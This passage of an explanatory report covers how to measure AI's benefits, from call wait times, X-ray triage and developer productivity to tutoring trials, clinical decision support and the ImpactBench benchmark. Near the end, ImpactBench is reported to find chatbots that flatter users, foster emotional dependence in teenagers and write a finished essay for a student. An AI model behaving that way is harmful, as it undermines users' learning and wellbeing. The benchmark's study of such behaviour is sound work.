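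An average wait of 0.6 minutes could mean that hardly anyone waits, or that nine in ten callers take callbacks, which are recorded as zero, and the rest hold for six minutes. The answer rate, the share of callers seeking an employee who reach one, is better evidence of progress because recording callbacks as zero cannot raise it. The Social Security Administration's figures for October to April put the answer rate at 54.7% in fiscal 2024, 48.4% in 2025 and 75% in 2026.

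The same figures show part of the tradeoff. From fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, the number of calls staff answered rose 40% on the 800 number but fell 20% on field offices' own lines, for a combined increase of 12%. In-person visitors do not seem to have suffered, since their average wait fell from 30 minutes to 21.

The agency also says its improvements have saved the public nearly 50 million hours of waiting, but it doesn't show how it calculated this. Staff answered 22.9 million calls on the 800 number from October 2025 to April 2026. If each of those callers had saved 25.6 minutes, the difference between the published averages for 2024 and 2026, the total would be about 10 million hours. The rest would have to come from other months and services, or from counting each automated call as an avoided wait.

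### When a faster answer helps

Someone who calls to ask when an office opens needs only the answer, so getting it sooner is a benefit in itself. But when someone calls about a disability claim, the call is a small part of a much longer wait. Initial decisions on these claims took an average of 195 days in the first seven months of fiscal 2026. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* shows that the agency beat its 2025 goal for speed of answer (15 minutes against a goal of 18) but missed its goal for disability decisions (226 days against a goal of 220).

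Medical scans provide a cleaner test of whether speeding up one step shortens the whole process, because researchers can randomise the speed-up. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff requested at five English hospital trusts. Software called qXR analysed every image. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted radiology staff to the X-rays it classified as suspicious, so that they could report those first. On the other days, staff could see the software's findings but got no alert.

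| Median time from X-ray to | No AI prioritisation | AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, but among those done within 14 days the median was also the same in both groups, at 8 days. The stage at which doctors found the cancers did not differ either.

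Thirteen hours is about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of ten days, so it could not have detected a 13-hour saving even if the saving had carried through in full. Their results, based on 558 cancers, are compatible with a time to diagnosis anywhere from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The results do rule out the large gain that a hospital would hope for in return for the extra cost and complexity.

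Faster reporting probably did so little because the next step had its own queue. The median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days in April 2025, and patients whose X-rays were reported half a day sooner still had to join that queue. In LungIMPACT, only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray. An earlier, much smaller trial by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. Radiographers in that trial reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial had only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

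Weaker studies of AI for chest X-rays have reported more encouraging results. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish hospital where the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after it introduced AI, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process. LungIMPACT's interim results from 2024, covered in AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, also looked better, but the full trial did not confirm them.

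Faster reports may still benefit patients, who often find the days between a test and its result the most worrying. The trial did not measure worry, and finishing a report 13 hours sooner relieves it only if someone tells the patient the result sooner.

The trial also suggests a gain that has little to do with reading order. For 53 of the cancers, the software had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human reader had reported it as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. Acting on the software's finding might have saved some of them weeks, though not necessarily the full 68 days, since a cancer that a radiologist misses may also be harder to confirm. Acting on such findings would also mean following up many false alarms. When experts reviewed X-rays on which the software and the human reader disagreed,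 they confirmed 1,306 of the lung nodules the software had marked and rejected 5,783.

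## Measuring labour time and labour cost saved

Besides claimants' waiting times, the managers of the invented benefits office want to know how much staff time AI saves, because wages are the office's largest expense. They can estimate the money saved by multiplying the hours saved by the hourly wage, but this leaves out several costs. People are also bad at judging how much time AI has saved them.

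### From minutes to money

The simple calculation multiplies the hours saved by the wage and subtracts the price of the software. A fuller version is

net benefit = *Hw* − *A* − *C* − *R* − *Q* + *F*

Here *H* is the hours saved on the task, *w* is the cost of an hour of the worker's time, and *A* is the cost of the AI. *C* is the cost of checking the AI's work, *R* is the cost of redoing what it got wrong, and *Q* is the harm from any fall in quality. *F* adjusts for what people do with the freed time. *Hw* values each freed hour at *w*, so *F* is positive if the new work is worth more than that and negative if it is worth less. *F* includes only this difference, because adding the whole value of the new work to *Hw* would count it twice.

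Suppose a caseworker costs the office £24 an hour, or 40p a minute, and an AI tool that drafts letters saves 30 minutes of typing a day.

| Item | Minutes a day | Value a day |
|---|---|---|
| Typing saved | +30 | +£12.00 |
| Checking the drafts | −12 | −£4.80 |
| Rewriting bad drafts | −5 | −£2.00 |
| Taking calls about unclear letters | −5 | −£2.00 |
| Software licence | | −£1.20 |
| Freed minutes too scattered to use | −5 | −£2.00 |
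| Net benefit | | £0.00 |

The office could truthfully report that the tool saves half an hour a day. The table makes the tool look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the time claimants spend trying to understand the unclear letters.

Valuing saved time at the wage could easily understate the benefit. After checking, rewriting and extra calls, the caseworker still has eight minutes a day left. Over a month of 20 working days, that adds up to two hours and 40 minutes, worth £64 at the caseworker's wage. It would be worth far more if the caseworker could set that time aside to settle a difficult claim before an eviction. The evaluator also needs to know whether the reported 30 minutes already allows for checking.

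### Asking staff how much time they saved

In a trial in the last three months of 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the 7,115 people who answered a survey near the end saved an average of 26 minutes a day, equivalent to 13 working days a year.

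Respondents picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts used the midpoint of each range, and 60 minutes for the highest. That understates the savings of anyone who saved more than an hour. But respondents had no way to report losing time. Someone whom Copilot slowed by 20 minutes a day could only choose the lowest range, so their loss could not offset a colleague's gain.

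Respondents also used Copilot more than non-respondents. Only 2% of respondents never used it, while about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If inactive licence holders saved no time and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used it, the average falls to about 21 minutes per licence. If only the respondents saved any time, it falls to nine minutes.

The trial had no comparison group, but the Department for Work and Pensions used one when it studied its own staff, surveying 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports the department's estimate that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, after adjusting for people's jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. The adjustment makes the figure more credible than a plain average of users' answers,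 but the figure still depends on how people perceive their own work.

Even a real saving may not lead to more or better work. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) describes the Department for Business and Trade's own evaluation, which used 1,000 licences. Resultsense (2025), a secondary source, reports that the department found no conclusive evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. The time may have been lost, like the scattered minutes in the table, or the evaluation may have been unable to detect a gain.

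### Timing the work

Experiments can avoid relying on anyone's sense of time saved. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025. The researchers estimated

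*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative *S* means that AI saved time.

*S* was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI. Before starting, the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

A task that takes two hours without AI would take about two hours and 23 minutes with it. A programmer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would estimate that the task takes almost three hours without AI, and would report saving 36 minutes when they had lost 23.

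The programmers recorded their own times in both conditions, so their mistake seems to have been in estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. The Copilot survey asked staff to make the same kind of estimate, which is a good reason to doubt its figure of 26 minutes. It doesn't follow that civil servants also lost time, since drafting a routine email is very different from changing code in a million-line codebase that the programmer already knows well.

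The slowdown is also an outdated measure of AI's effect on programmers. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
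| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, though both intervals include zero. METR believes the figures probably understate the saving, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI.

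The result can change a lot if participants keep a few tasks out of the experiment. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time on two of them and cut it by 5% on the rest. The true average saving is 14%, but if the programmer leaves out the two tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving is only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. In July 2026, METR still considered it very difficult to measure researchers' gains accurately with an experiment (METR, 2026).

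Larger trials have avoided some of these problems by giving randomly chosen employees access to a tool and counting the tasks they complete. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three such trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Among 4,867 programmers, those with an early AI tool that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about ten percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Less experienced programmers gained more, which may partly explain why the veterans in Becker's trial did so badly. But the number of completed tasks can rise if people split the same work into smaller pieces, whereas the programmers in METR's trials had defined each task before the coin flip.

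### What payroll records add

If AI saves employers a lot of labour, it should eventually affect how many hours they pay for. Denmark is a good place to test this because researchers there can link surveys to official records of people's jobs and pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked these sources for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and customer support. They compared workers who adopted chatbots with those who did not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

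Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly 13 minutes a day in a 37-hour week. But the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because most contracts fix working hours. Someone who finishes a report 13 minutes early is still paid for the full day, and payroll records don't show whether that person used the time to help a client or take a break. The records are good evidence that employers had not yet cut hours or raised pay, but weak evidence about whether AI saved time. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could take over whole tasks.

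Newer payroll evidence suggests that AI may affect hiring before it affects the hours or pay of existing staff. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. The comparison allows for problems that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. It can't rule out everything else that may have reduced demand for junior programmers in particular, such as overhiring during the pandemic.

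### More code, but how much more software?

There are unusually good records of what programmers do with AI, because software platforms log each piece of work. A *pull request* is a set of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before merging them into the product. In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

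The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate the gain because it grows with practice.

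The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of tiny ones fell. But much of the extra work went to reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing.

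This is the checking cost *C*, and the company partly avoided it by checking less. So far there is no sign of a sharp fall in quality, as developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. That is reassuring, but it doesn't account for security flaws that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to software that people can use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because a developer from the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

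With all the tools together, developers made 180% more *commits*, the small bundles of changes that programmers save as they work. They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people use. These figures slightly overstate the gap between commits and releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the most independent agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

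Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. How much this limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage of production in which AI-written code *X* and human work *L* carry equal weight (a simplification for illustration), that implies

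output = (½*X*^−3 + ½*L*^−3)^(−1/3)

If *X* = *L* = 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. An unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26, because people still have to do the rest. Once AI has doubled the code, a firm with this production process would gain much more from speeding up review than from generating more code.

A software release benefits people only if someone uses it. The researchers found more new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that firms write for themselves, which can be very valuable even with only ten users.

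Another way to measure the gain is to estimate how long AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, did this for 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by asking AI models to estimate the time for each accepted change. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' days produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI.

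In any job, multiplying the hours saved per task by the number of tasks done with AI can overstate the gain if people do more tasks because AI makes them faster. Suppose AI cuts the time to write a report from ten hours to one, and an analyst who used to write one report a week now writes five. Multiplying gives 5 × 9 = 45 hours saved, but only the first report saves nine. The analyst did not think the other four were worth ten hours each, or they would already have written them. Each is worth between one hour and ten, so the total gain lies between nine hours and 45.

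The same problem affects claims about AI companies. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers' total output at least doubled. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues also dispute the modelling.

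### What the AI costs

At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold. But $856 a month is only about $41 per working day. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the tool pays for itself by saving about 25 minutes a day, not counting reviewers' extra work.

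The more AI costs to use, the more labour time it has to save to break even. If a researcher costs $300 an hour and uses $1,200 of AI a day, the AI has to save four hours of the researcher's time each day.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's own use of AI agents with the cost of human labour. List prices may overstate what the AI costs OpenAI, because it runs its own models. The true cost is little more than the electricity if the computers would otherwise stand idle, but close to the list price if OpenAI could have sold the computing time to customers, since it gives up that income. Researchers who don't pay the bill may use AI for tasks worth much less than the AI costs, so heavy use is poor evidence of an equally large benefit.

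The cost and the hours saved need to come from the same period. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates that researchers' use of coding agents has recently grown at a rate that would increase it about eightfold in three months. An analyst who combined a summer bill with an autumn estimate of hours saved could make the tool look much cheaper than it is.

### When a firm cuts the jobs

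A firm can turn saved hours into lower labour costs by employing fewer people, but only if the work no longer needs doing. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, accepted that it still needed the 45 roles and let the staff stay.

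The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If calls would have risen by 5,000 a week without the bot, and the bot removed 2,000, staff would still have had 3,000 more than before. But 2,000 calls also look too few to justify cutting 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, they would take 333 hours a week, which is the work of about nine full-time employees.

Even when the work disappears, the saving on wages is usually larger than the gain to society. Suppose an office replaces a clerk who earns £30,000 a year with an AI system that costs £5,000 and does the job equally well. The clerk spends six months looking for work, then finds a job at £24,000 a year. Assume the clerk values their free time while unemployed at £3,000, and ignore taxes and benefits.

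| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Office | +£25,000 | +£25,000 |
| Clerk | −£15,000 | −£6,000 |
| Total | +£10,000 | +£19,000 |

The office reports a saving of £25,000 in both years. In the first year, £15,000 of that is a transfer from the clerk. The real gain is what the clerk produces in the new job, plus the value of the free time, minus the cost of the AI. If the clerk never finds another job, the total in later years could be close to zero or negative. The table also leaves out the stress of losing a job and counts a pound equally whoever gets it. With the Treasury's welfare weights, the clerk's loss would count for more if the clerk were poorer than the people who gained.

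Those people may be the firm's owners or its customers. If competition forces the firm to pass on the full £25,000 in lower prices, customers gain it as consumer surplus and the owners keep none of it, so an analyst should count it only once.

Lost wages can also affect other firms, because workers are customers too. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model a local economy in which the money that people spend on services is

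*M* = *M*₀ + μ*wL*

where *M*₀ is spending that doesn't depend on local service jobs, *wL* is the total wages of local service workers, and μ is the share of those wages they spend on local services. A firm that replaces staff keeps the whole saving on wages but bears only a tiny part of the resulting fall in *M*. As *M* falls, other firms can no longer afford their own teams and automate too. Under some conditions everyone ends up in a poorer local economy, even though keeping the workers would have been better for the firms as well.

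This is a theoretical possibility that depends on how much AI can do without people. In the model's main numerical example, firms are better off keeping their teams when AI tools need moderate human help, and the trap appears only when AI is highly independent. Owners and AI companies also spend their extra income, so other places gain part of what one town loses.

AI also creates jobs. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, disputes the economist Paul Krugman's claim that ordinary Americans get hardly any of the benefits. Smith points out that construction employment has risen since late 2022, with the largest gains among the kinds of workers who build data centres, and that construction workers' real wages have risen too. These gains belong in the calculation, but counting the full pay of a new construction job would overstate the gain, just as counting the full pay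 of a lost office job would overstate the loss. An electrician who leaves a housing project for a data centre gains only the difference in pay, and the housing project may fall behind.

The US national accounts show that labour's share of income has fallen since peaking around 1970. This share is the part of total income from production that goes to employees as pay and benefits.

A fall in labour's share of income doesn't have to mean lower pay. If total income grew by 4% while labour's share fell from 51% to 50%, workers' total pay would still rise by about 2%. We also can't tell from the share how much of any recent fall is due to AI, since the decline began decades before chatbots. Still, the falling share is a reason not to treat lower labour costs as a gain for everyone in a national estimate of benefit.

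## Measuring reported outcomes and wellbeing

Phone logs show how quickly calls were answered and payroll records show what the office spent on staff, but neither shows what happened to the callers. To find out, evaluators have to ask people, test them or have an expert judge the service they received. These methods can give different results for the same AI system. In one trial at 19 universities, AI raised exam scores without making students more satisfied with their courses.

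### Who answers, and what they leave out

| Measure | Typical question | Who answers | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | "How satisfied were you with this call?" | Users who reply | Non-response, wanting to please |
| Patient-reported health | "Are you feeling better?" | Patients, days or weeks after a visit | Short horizon, and most people recover anyway |
| Life satisfaction | "How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10?" | A sample of the people affected | Adaptation, and small effects are hard to detect |
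| Test score | Exam questions | Students | Short horizon, and AI may have done the work |
| Expert rating | "Was this diagnosis appropriate?" | Professionals who read the records | Good records can hide poor results |

Suppose a benefits office texts a survey to 100 people who called its AI phone line, and 36 of the 40 who reply are satisfied. The office can truthfully report 90% satisfaction among respondents, but the figure for all 100 callers could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were satisfied, to 96%, if all of them were. Non-response is a particular problem with AI phone lines because callers whom the software misunderstands may hang up before they get the survey.

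Those who do reply may want to please whoever is asking, especially if it is their employer or a clinic they will need again. Their standards also change. Callers used to ten-second answers may rate a one-minute wait worse than they once rated 25 minutes on hold.

Adaptation affects life satisfaction too. A pensioner who loses their home might rate their life at 3 that month and at 5 a year later, while still in temporary housing. They may feel better, or they may have lowered their idea of what a 5 means, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

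A single AI system also rarely changes life satisfaction enough for anyone to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread) is 2 points, and settling a claim correctly raises the claimant's score by 0.2, a study comparing people with settled and unsettled claims would need about 1,600 people in each group. But the phone agent adds only five correct settlements per hundred claims, so it raises the average claimant's score by 0.01 points. Detecting that would take 640,000 people in each group. The office would do better to measure the agent's effect on settlements and use other evidence for how settlements affect people's lives.

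### Tests, grades and learning

Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.1 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. Results on this scale differed widely across three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026.

The largest gain was in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a trial in 48 maths classrooms there. Half of the classrooms, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini chatbot in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs, and the chatbot mostly asked guiding questions. Students in these classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than those who had only ordinary lessons, enough to move an average student to the 60th percentile. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or very large.

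Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics from the weeks of the trial, and the rest covered broader or earlier material. A bigger limitation is that data collection ended on 10 December 2025, five days after the last lessons, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Nobody knows how much of the gain lasted until the following summer.

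Google and Fab AI also describe the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Such conversions depend heavily on the benchmark, because the same improvement on a test counts as more "years" where students usually learn less in a year. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), an article about a maths tutor in Arizona, reports that a research organisation equated 0.11 SD with about three months of learning. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would be worth about seven months.

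The average also hides a large difference between students. The gain from Gemini was about 0.2 SD larger for each additional SD in a student's starting score. That implies a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average, but only about 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below.

The second trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), covered only struggling students. They attended daily remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Randomly chosen year groups practised on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, which they could open with one click. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software. Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores on the district's regular maths test by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as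 much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

Khanmigo may have added little because students did not use it much. Although 96% of them messaged it at least once, the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Counting everyone who had tried the tutor would show near-universal adoption despite this limited use.

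The third trial, at the University of Maryland, seemed to show that AI did harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add an AI study assistant to their course pages. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Participation in online coursework was also 0.90 SD lower among students with access.

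It seems unlikely that the assistant itself lowered grades that much. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only about 15% of the students who had access used it. If those students accounted for the whole 0.37 SD drop, their grades would have fallen by an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Yet about 40% of them used the assistant for only one session.

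The education professor Bartanen (2026) concludes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that any real effect must have had some other cause. For example, instructors who had the assistant may have taught or marked differently, or that group may by chance have included tougher markers. The university's provost told Palmer that the study had produced no clear findings.

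Final grades are also a poor measure of learning when students can get AI to do their homework. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examined more than 500,000 university grades. The Decoder reports that the share of As rose by 13 percentage points in the courses most exposed to AI, and that homework rather than exams drove the increase. The Maryland students in every group could use other chatbots.

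Supervised exams avoid this problem. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. They randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. Scores on exams that students took without AI rose by 0.26 SD when analyzed by class average and by 0.32 SD when analyzed by individual student.

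This gain did not show up in course evaluations, where students with the tools were no more satisfied than those without, and perhaps slightly less. Yet in a separate survey of the classes with AI, 16 times as many students said AI had improved the course as said it had made the course worse. Only 2,019 of 4,898 students replied to that survey, and it had no comparison group. A university would have thought AI very popular or useless depending on whether it relied on the survey or the course evaluations.

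Satisfaction and interest still matter, partly because a bored student may drop the subject. In another randomised trial, students found AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important (reported in Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). An evaluation that counted only the teachers' time savings would have missed this.

### Better notes, similar patients

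Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have about three years of medical training. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the clinician's notes during a visit, but the clinician makes all the decisions. A green signal means no concerns, yellow is advisory, and red is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

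Staff at Penda and OpenAI ran the first large study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), which compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a later randomised trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients.

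| Who judged | First study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who used the tool | All said it improved their care, 75% "substantially" | |
| Experts who read the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
| Patients | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Median satisfaction 4 out of 5 in both groups |
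| Experts who reviewed patients' outcomes | | Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

Neither study found a significant difference in patients' health. The raw rate of treatment failure in the trial was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups of clinicians worked in different mixes of clinics. After adjusting for this, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that there were five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

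One reason for the gap is that most of the errors had no effect that patients noticed. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool prevented one treatment error per 13.9 visits, or in about 7% of visits. If that was a 13% reduction, clinicians without the tool made treatment errors in about 55% of visits. Yet only 4.3% of their patients said they were not feeling better. Most minor infections clear up even after a poor prescription, so a tool can prevent many errors without changing how many people recover within two weeks.

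The experts also rated what clinicians wrote down, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. In the trial, clinicians with AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly (42% of relevant cases, against 46% without it), though there were too few cases to rule out a real benefit. Using an AI rater could make it harder to tell better notes from better care. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model rate the visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. This may be because the two models' outputs reflect similar standards for good notes.

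Clinicians also often ignored the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918, but clinicians followed it fully in only 195.

Fourteen days is also too short to detect some of the most valuable effects. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping to catch an infant's congenital heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. One story can't show how often this happens, but a missed heart defect might not count as a treatment failure until months or years later. A longer follow-up would test such cases better than another round of expert ratings.

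### Scoring the chatbot instead of the person

Studies that follow people for years can't keep up with developers, who replace their models every few months. ImpactBench, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several partners launched in October 2026, is faster because it scores how chatbots behave. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues started with 809 metrics, each describing a behaviour and whether it is good or bad for people. For example, supporting a student's own reasoning is labelled good, and flattery is labelled bad.

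For each metric, an AI system plays a user and talks to the chatbot, often pushing back to test whether good behaviour lasts. A second AI system, the judge, reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, six per metric for each model.

The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. Scores were lowest for learning and skill development, where models avoided the harmful behaviours only 16.3% of the time. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) gives the example of a stressed student who asked for help with an essay. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but a few turns later it gave the student a finished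 essay.

Human experts reviewed some of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 83.3% of them. Because two raters who guessed would also agree some of the time, the researchers report Cohen's kappa as well, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa is 0.667, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%, so

(0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667

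The judge therefore got two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. That is good enough to show broad patterns, but disagreement in one case in six matters a lot for very high or low scores. If the judge's mistakes were equally common in both directions, a model that always behaved badly would still seem to pass about 17% of its tests. The true score for avoiding harm to learning, measured at 16.3%, could then be close to zero. If the judge is too strict in that area, the true score could instead be well above 16.3%.

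Even a perfect judge would measure only the chatbot's side of the conversation. The tutors in Tennessee and Sierra Leone behaved similarly, asking questions instead of giving answers. The gains differed because students in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, in lessons their teachers had planned around it, while those in Tennessee mostly ignored Khanmigo. ImpactBench's simulated users always reply, so it can't detect when people would ignore a chatbot.

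The effect of a model's behaviour also depends on the user. Writing an essay for someone may deprive a student of practice they need, but save time for a person who already writes well. In the simulated conversations, models encouraged emotional dependence more often with teenagers than with adults. That is a good reason to study real teenagers, who may react very differently from AI systems playing them.

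### Trials that measured people

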